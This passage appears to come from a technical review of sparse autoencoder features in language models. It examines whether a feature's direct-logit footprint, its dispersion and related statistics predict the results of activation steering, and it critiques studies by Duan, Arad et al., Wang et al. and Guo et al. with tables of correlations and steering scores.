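If a narrow footprint has an excess kurtosis of 50 and the indirect effect is Gaussian and half as large, the full effect has an excess kurtosis of 32 and still looks narrow. If the Gaussian indirect effect is instead twice as large as the direct one, the excess kurtosis of the full effect falls to 2. When the footprint is Gaussian and an equally narrow indirect effect is twice its size, the full effect again has an excess kurtosis of 32, but this can't be seen from the footprint alone.

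The results for Gemma-3-1B suggest that the indirect part matters most far from the output, so a footprint's dispersion should be least reliable in early layers. There is also some evidence that indirect effects reveal coherent groups of tokens that footprints don't show. Lee and colleagues asked a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how well each feature's 25 top tokens fitted a single theme. The average was 4.1 to 5.1 for footprints and 5.3 to 7.0 with all paths included. However, these ratings don't measure how widely the effects are spread.

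To measure the dispersion of the full effect directly, it is better to calculate it for each text and then average the results. Averaging the effects over the texts first can make a feature that always acts narrowly look broad, a problem that footprints don't have. Suppose a copying feature raises exactly one token in each of 100 texts, but a different token every time. The effective number of tokens is 1 in each text, but 100 for the averaged effects. The order should matter much more at layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B, where most of the effect varies with the context, than at layer 22, where most of it stays the same.

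## Using the footprint to predict the results of steering

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, and it often changes more than the researcher intended. The same feature can push the output in different directions on different texts, or change the activations of unrelated features in later layers. Researchers usually discover these effects only by steering and looking at the results. If they could use footprints to identify such features in advance, they would save a lot of work.

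Duan, in a single-author preprint, gives a reason to expect that footprints might predict the results of steering. When steering is weak, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to its strength. The footprint is the direct part of that change, so a broad footprint suggests diffuse changes to the output.

This argument is plausible for the number of tokens affected, at least near the output, but less convincing for other side effects. If no layers followed the SAE, steering with feature Q from the eight-token example would change the logits in almost the same way on every text, even though Q's footprint is as broad as possible. Features in later layers also respond to d through their own encoder vectors, not through the unembedding. Duan offers the argument only as motivation for an experiment.

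### Stability and collateral spread

Duan took 300 features from one SAE in each of four models, leaving out features that almost never or almost always fire. He added each feature's decoder direction, at strength 1, at the last position of 48-token Wikipedia passages. For each feature, 16 passages activated it strongly, 16 were random, and 16 activated it weakly or not at all.

Let Δ_i be the change in the logits on passage i, and let Δ̄ be the average change over all passages. The main measures are:

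signed stability = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

absolute stability = average of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

collateral count = average number of later features whose activation changes by more than 0.05

collateral per effect = collateral count / average length of Δ_i

Absolute stability also gives a high score to a feature that pushes the output one way on some texts and the opposite way on others. The collateral count comes from a second SAE at a later layer and covers only a fixed set of that SAE's frequently active features.

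None of these measures records how many tokens the steering affects. The experiment therefore tests whether footprints predict inconsistent effects and disturbance of other features, but not whether a broad footprint leads to a diffuse change in the output.

The steering is also very weak. In GPT-2 small, the average logit change had a length of about 3.5 to 3.8, or about 0.016 per token when spread over 50,257 tokens. In Pythia-70M it was about 0.15 per token. Halving or doubling the strength in GPT-2 small left the stability of the best-behaved features at 0.60, as expected if the linear approximation holds. These results are for weak steering, and steering strong enough to change what a model writes may behave differently.

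### What the footprints predicted

Duan grouped the statistics available before steering into four families:

- **Decoder geometry:** the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and "crowding", which is how close the decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary
- **Activation:** how often and how strongly the feature fires
- **Co-activation:** which other features fire at the same time
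- **Direct-logit:** the footprint's length, its largest absolute entry, its absolute-mass entropy and its top-k share

He used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each steering measure from these statistics. In five-fold cross-validation, he fitted the model on 240 features and predicted the other 60, repeating this until every feature had a prediction. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values. "All families" leaves out the statistics on activation strength.

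| Target and predictors | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute stability, footprint only | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Absolute stability, all families | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Signed stability, footprint only | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Signed stability, all families | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Collateral count, footprint only | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
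| Collateral count, all families | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

With 300 features, two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative, by chance. The footprint statistics therefore don't detectably predict the collateral count in GPT-2 small or Gemma, but in Pythia they predict it nearly as well as all the families combined. They predict signed stability moderately well in all four models.

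The number of layers after the SAE may explain part of the difference between models. Pythia has only one layer after it, compared with four in GPT-2 small, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. When Duan steered on new texts, average stability was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, and only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. In those last two models, most of a feature's effect on the logits therefore changes from text to text, and a footprint cannot represent that part of the effect. But the four models also have different kinds of SAE, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

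### Size or dispersion

The footprint's length (its L2 norm) predicted the collateral count better than any other single footprint statistic. The correlation was 0.39 in Pythia and 0.46 in Llama, so features with larger footprints tended to disturb more of the later features.

Some of this follows from how Duan counts later features, which is only when their activation changes by more than 0.05. A stronger push will therefore usually raise the count even if it is no less precise. In Llama, where decoder directions vary in length, a longer direction gives both a larger footprint and a stronger push. Decoder length alone correlated at 0.41 with the collateral count and at 0.73 with the size of the change in the logits. The result for Pythia needs another explanation, because its decoder directions all have the same length.

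The preprint gives no separate correlations for footprint entropy or top-k share, in the main text or the appendices. Its appendix on a larger Llama dictionary lists the 15 strongest correlations between single statistics and the main targets, the weakest of which is 0.35. Footprint entropy isn't among them, so its correlation with any of those targets was probably weaker than that. (The list does include two other entropies, but they describe when a feature fires.)

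One indirect sign that shape matters comes from Pythia, where no single statistic had a correlation above 0.39 with the collateral count, but the footprint statistics together reached 0.59. Length alone therefore can't account for the result. The improvement must come from combining length with the largest entry, the entropy or the top-k share. Even the largest entry adds information about shape, because its ratio to the length roughly measures concentration. Without the regression coefficients, we can't tell which of these statistics helped, or whether broad footprints went with more collateral changes or fewer. In Llama, combining the statistics raised the correlation only from 0.46 to 0.51.

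Duan also checked whether stability was predictable after removing the part explained by the size of the logit change, the steering strength and the feature's usual activation. In Llama, the correlation for the footprint statistics fell from 0.33 to 0.07 for signed stability and from 0.22 to −0.03 for absolute stability. All families of predictors together still reached 0.37 and 0.29, respectively. The footprint's apparent ability to predict stability in Llama therefore came mostly from size. The preprint doesn't give the corresponding figures for the footprint statistics in the other three models.

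The evidence that a footprint's size predicts the results of steering is much stronger than the evidence that its dispersion does. One could isolate the contribution of dispersion by predicting collateral per effect from footprint length alone, then checking how much adding a scale-free measure such as excess kurtosis improves the prediction.

### Choosing features for new texts

Duan tested whether the predictions help in practice to choose features. He trained a model on some of the features to predict a "cleanliness" score, which rewards high absolute stability and low collateral per effect. He then ranked the remaining features by predicted score, took groups from the top and bottom of the ranking, and steered with them on new texts. To keep the groups comparable, he used only features with a middling predicted effect size.

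The table shows results for predictions that used only footprint statistics. Duan did not run this version on GPT-2 small or Gemma. "Llama, 32K" and "Llama, 128K" are SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features at the same place in the same model.

| Measure | Group | Pythia-70M | Llama, 32K | Llama, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute stability | predicted clean | 0.864 | 0.219 | 0.258 |
| | predicted messy | 0.807 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
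| | p-value | 0.000009 | 0.068 | 0.012 |
| Collateral per effect | predicted clean | 0.708 | 0.236 | 0.249 |
| | predicted messy | 0.694 | 0.256 | 0.265 |
| | p-value | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Length of logit change | predicted clean | 38.0 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| | predicted messy | 32.6 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| | p-value | 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.050 |

In Pythia, the features predicted to be clean were cleaner only in that they were clearly more stable. But they changed the logits more and disturbed more of the later features, 26.9 on average compared with 22.6.

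A rough calculation shows that the clean features were more stable because the part of their effect that is the same on every text was larger. If a feature's logit changes all have length E and stability S, this constant part has length S·E, and the part that varies has length E·√(1 − S²). In Pythia, the constant part was about 33 for the clean group and 26 for the messy group, while the varying part was about 19 for both. One would expect this if the predictions mainly favoured features with large footprints.

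No result was significant in the smaller Llama dictionary. In the larger one, the clean group was significantly more stable, but Duan ran six such tests on that dictionary, and multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this gives 0.07. The groups also differed in effect size, but the difference was only borderline significant.

The larger dictionary also weakened the result for the combined predictors. With 32,000 features, they selected features with significantly less collateral per effect (0.209 compared with 0.281), but with 128,000 the difference was smaller and no longer significant. A selection rule that works for one SAE may therefore fail for another in the same model.

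### Testing whether a feature produces its top tokens

A researcher can also amplify a feature once and measure what the model does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use the footprint to decide what to look for. They take the 20 tokens a feature promotes most and compute two scores:

input score = share of the tokens that activate the feature most that are among the 20

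output score = P(after amplifying) − P(before)

P = (1 − rank / V) × probability

The output score uses the rank and probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest after the prompt "In my experience,". The feature is amplified by adding ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. Because V is so large, the rank hardly matters for any likely token. Even a token ranked 100th out of 256,000 keeps 99.96% of its probability, so the score is essentially the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens.

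Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and low input scores. Features in between scored low on both.

The footprint of an early-layer feature can be misleading about the results of steering. For example, one feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B most strongly promotes five tokens that are all forms of "primary", and it has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Gemma's tied embeddings explain why the footprint differs from the steered output. By contrast, a layer 22 feature that promotes forms of "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and amplifying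 it to a suitable strength made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair.

To test whether the output score identifies good features for steering, they generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many of the feature's top 20 tokens appeared in each text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average. The agreement is not surprising, because the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature makes one of those 20 tokens likely.

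A second test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered answers on whether they include the intended concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. Each rating runs from 0 to 2, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For Gemma-2-9B, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

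Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally reported. Relative to their own results without selection, the gains are 86% and 21%. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, while the scores for other steering methods cover all concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about 1.07.

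The output score depends partly on how concentrated a feature's effect is. If a feature raises almost 1,900 "-ing" verbs by the same amount, it can't make any one of them very likely, so its score will tend to be low even if it reliably makes the model write "-ing" verbs. The success of the output score is therefore consistent with narrow features being easier to steer with, but doesn't show that they are. Testing this would require comparing narrow and broad features with equally strong effects.

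### Interpretability and token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which of 14 other passages would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

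They compared the two rankings of the SAEs with Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Assuming no ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was not significant among those with hundreds of active features per token.

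The result suggests that a good description of what activates features only weakly predicts how useful they are for steering. However, each SAE's scores are averages over 100 features, so the result doesn't show how well a single feature's interpretability predicts its own usefulness.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence. If p_1 to p_k are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

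C_k = −(1/k) Σ_i≤k ln p_i

Δ token confidence = C_k(after amplifying) − C_k(before)

They use k = 1, so C depends only on the probability of the most likely token. If amplifying a feature raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.6, C falls from 2.3 to 0.5, a change of −1.8. A negative change therefore means a more confident prediction.

This resembles a measure of dispersion for the full effect, but Wang and colleagues rank features by the size of the change regardless of its sign, so a feature that makes the model much less certain can rank as high as one that makes it much more certain. The criterion also doesn't take into account which token becomes likely, so unlike the output score, it doesn't depend on the footprint.

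| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table work out to gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, including one for Gemma-2-9B where it reached 0.389 compared with 0.143.

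Wang and colleagues also used steering to select the features. They formed several subsets of features by the size of the confidence change, measured how well each subset steered, and kept the best one for each SAE. Taking the best of several noisy results tends to inflate the score, and the extra steering runs mean the method needs more compute than its definition suggests.

After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero.

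### Predicting steering from gradients

Many researchers steer with features whose activations correlate with the behaviour they want to change. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the most strongly correlated features was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why no statistic based only on ordinary activations and outputs can determine the effect of steering in general, or even its sign. Ordinary texts show how a model responds only to the activations they produce, and adding a decoder direction usually creates an activation they don't produce. Two models could therefore agree on every ordinary text but respond in opposite ways to the added direction.

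This objection doesn't apply to footprints, which come from the model's weights but leave out the later layers. Guo and colleagues include those layers by using a gradient:

attribution = average over prompts of (change made to the activations) · (gradient of ln p_t)

Here t is the answer token, and the change is the steering strength times d. The gradient runs back from the output through the softmax, the final normalisation and every later layer to the SAE.

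The attribution is closely related to the footprint. With no later layers and a fixed σ, the attribution per unit of strength on a single prompt is:

d · (gradient of ln p_t) = (r_t − Σ_j p_j r_j) / σ

This is the footprint's entry for the answer minus the average of all entries, weighted by each token's current probability. Tokens with almost no probability contribute almost nothing to the average, so a broad footprint can have a narrow effect on one prompt. For example, if a feature raises 1,000 tokens but only one is plausible in the context, it acts almost like a feature for that single token.

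The next table compares what each method requires.

| Method | Includes later layers? | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | no | one matrix product per feature, no text |
| Output score | yes | the footprint, plus one forward pass per feature |
| Δ token confidence | yes | one forward pass per feature, plus a shared baseline |
| Attribution | yes, for small changes | one forward and one backward pass per prompt, for all features at once |

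In Gemma-2-2B, a footprint takes about 0.6 billion multiplications, while a forward pass takes about 2.6 billion per token. Measuring the output for a five-token prompt takes roughly 20 times as many multiplications as a footprint, which is still practical for a dictionary of 16,384 features. Attribution is most efficient when there are many features and one answer of interest, while a footprint covers every token in the vocabulary for one feature.

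Guo and colleagues tested attribution in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For very small steps, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, attribution gave the right sign for all 380 pairs of feature and task and explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the measured effects. This mainly confirms that the calculation is correct, since a gradient is by definition accurate for small enough steps. The comparison with a correlation-based prediction is more informative, because the slope of a regression on the feature's score in ordinary texts was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect.

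Attribution was still useful at a more realistic strength, the highest activation each feature reached on the test prompts. Guo and colleagues made 28 comparisons between candidate features at this strength. Attribution ranked the feature with the largest measured effect first in 16 of them, while a feature-importance score did so in three and the regression slope in one.

At that strength, the measured effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half in 4–24% of the pairs chosen by the importance score, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the share rose to 65–74%. For pairs chosen by the regression slope, it rose from 7–15% to 39–60%.

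A linear prediction can fail at large strengths even without any later layers. In the eight-token example, the first token starts at a probability of 12.5%, and the attribution predicts that steering with feature P at strength 1 will raise its log-probability by 7. The actual increase is only 2.08, because that brings the probability to 99.8% and it can't exceed 100%. The output score avoids this problem by running the model with the feature strongly amplified, but a score measured at one strength may not hold at another.
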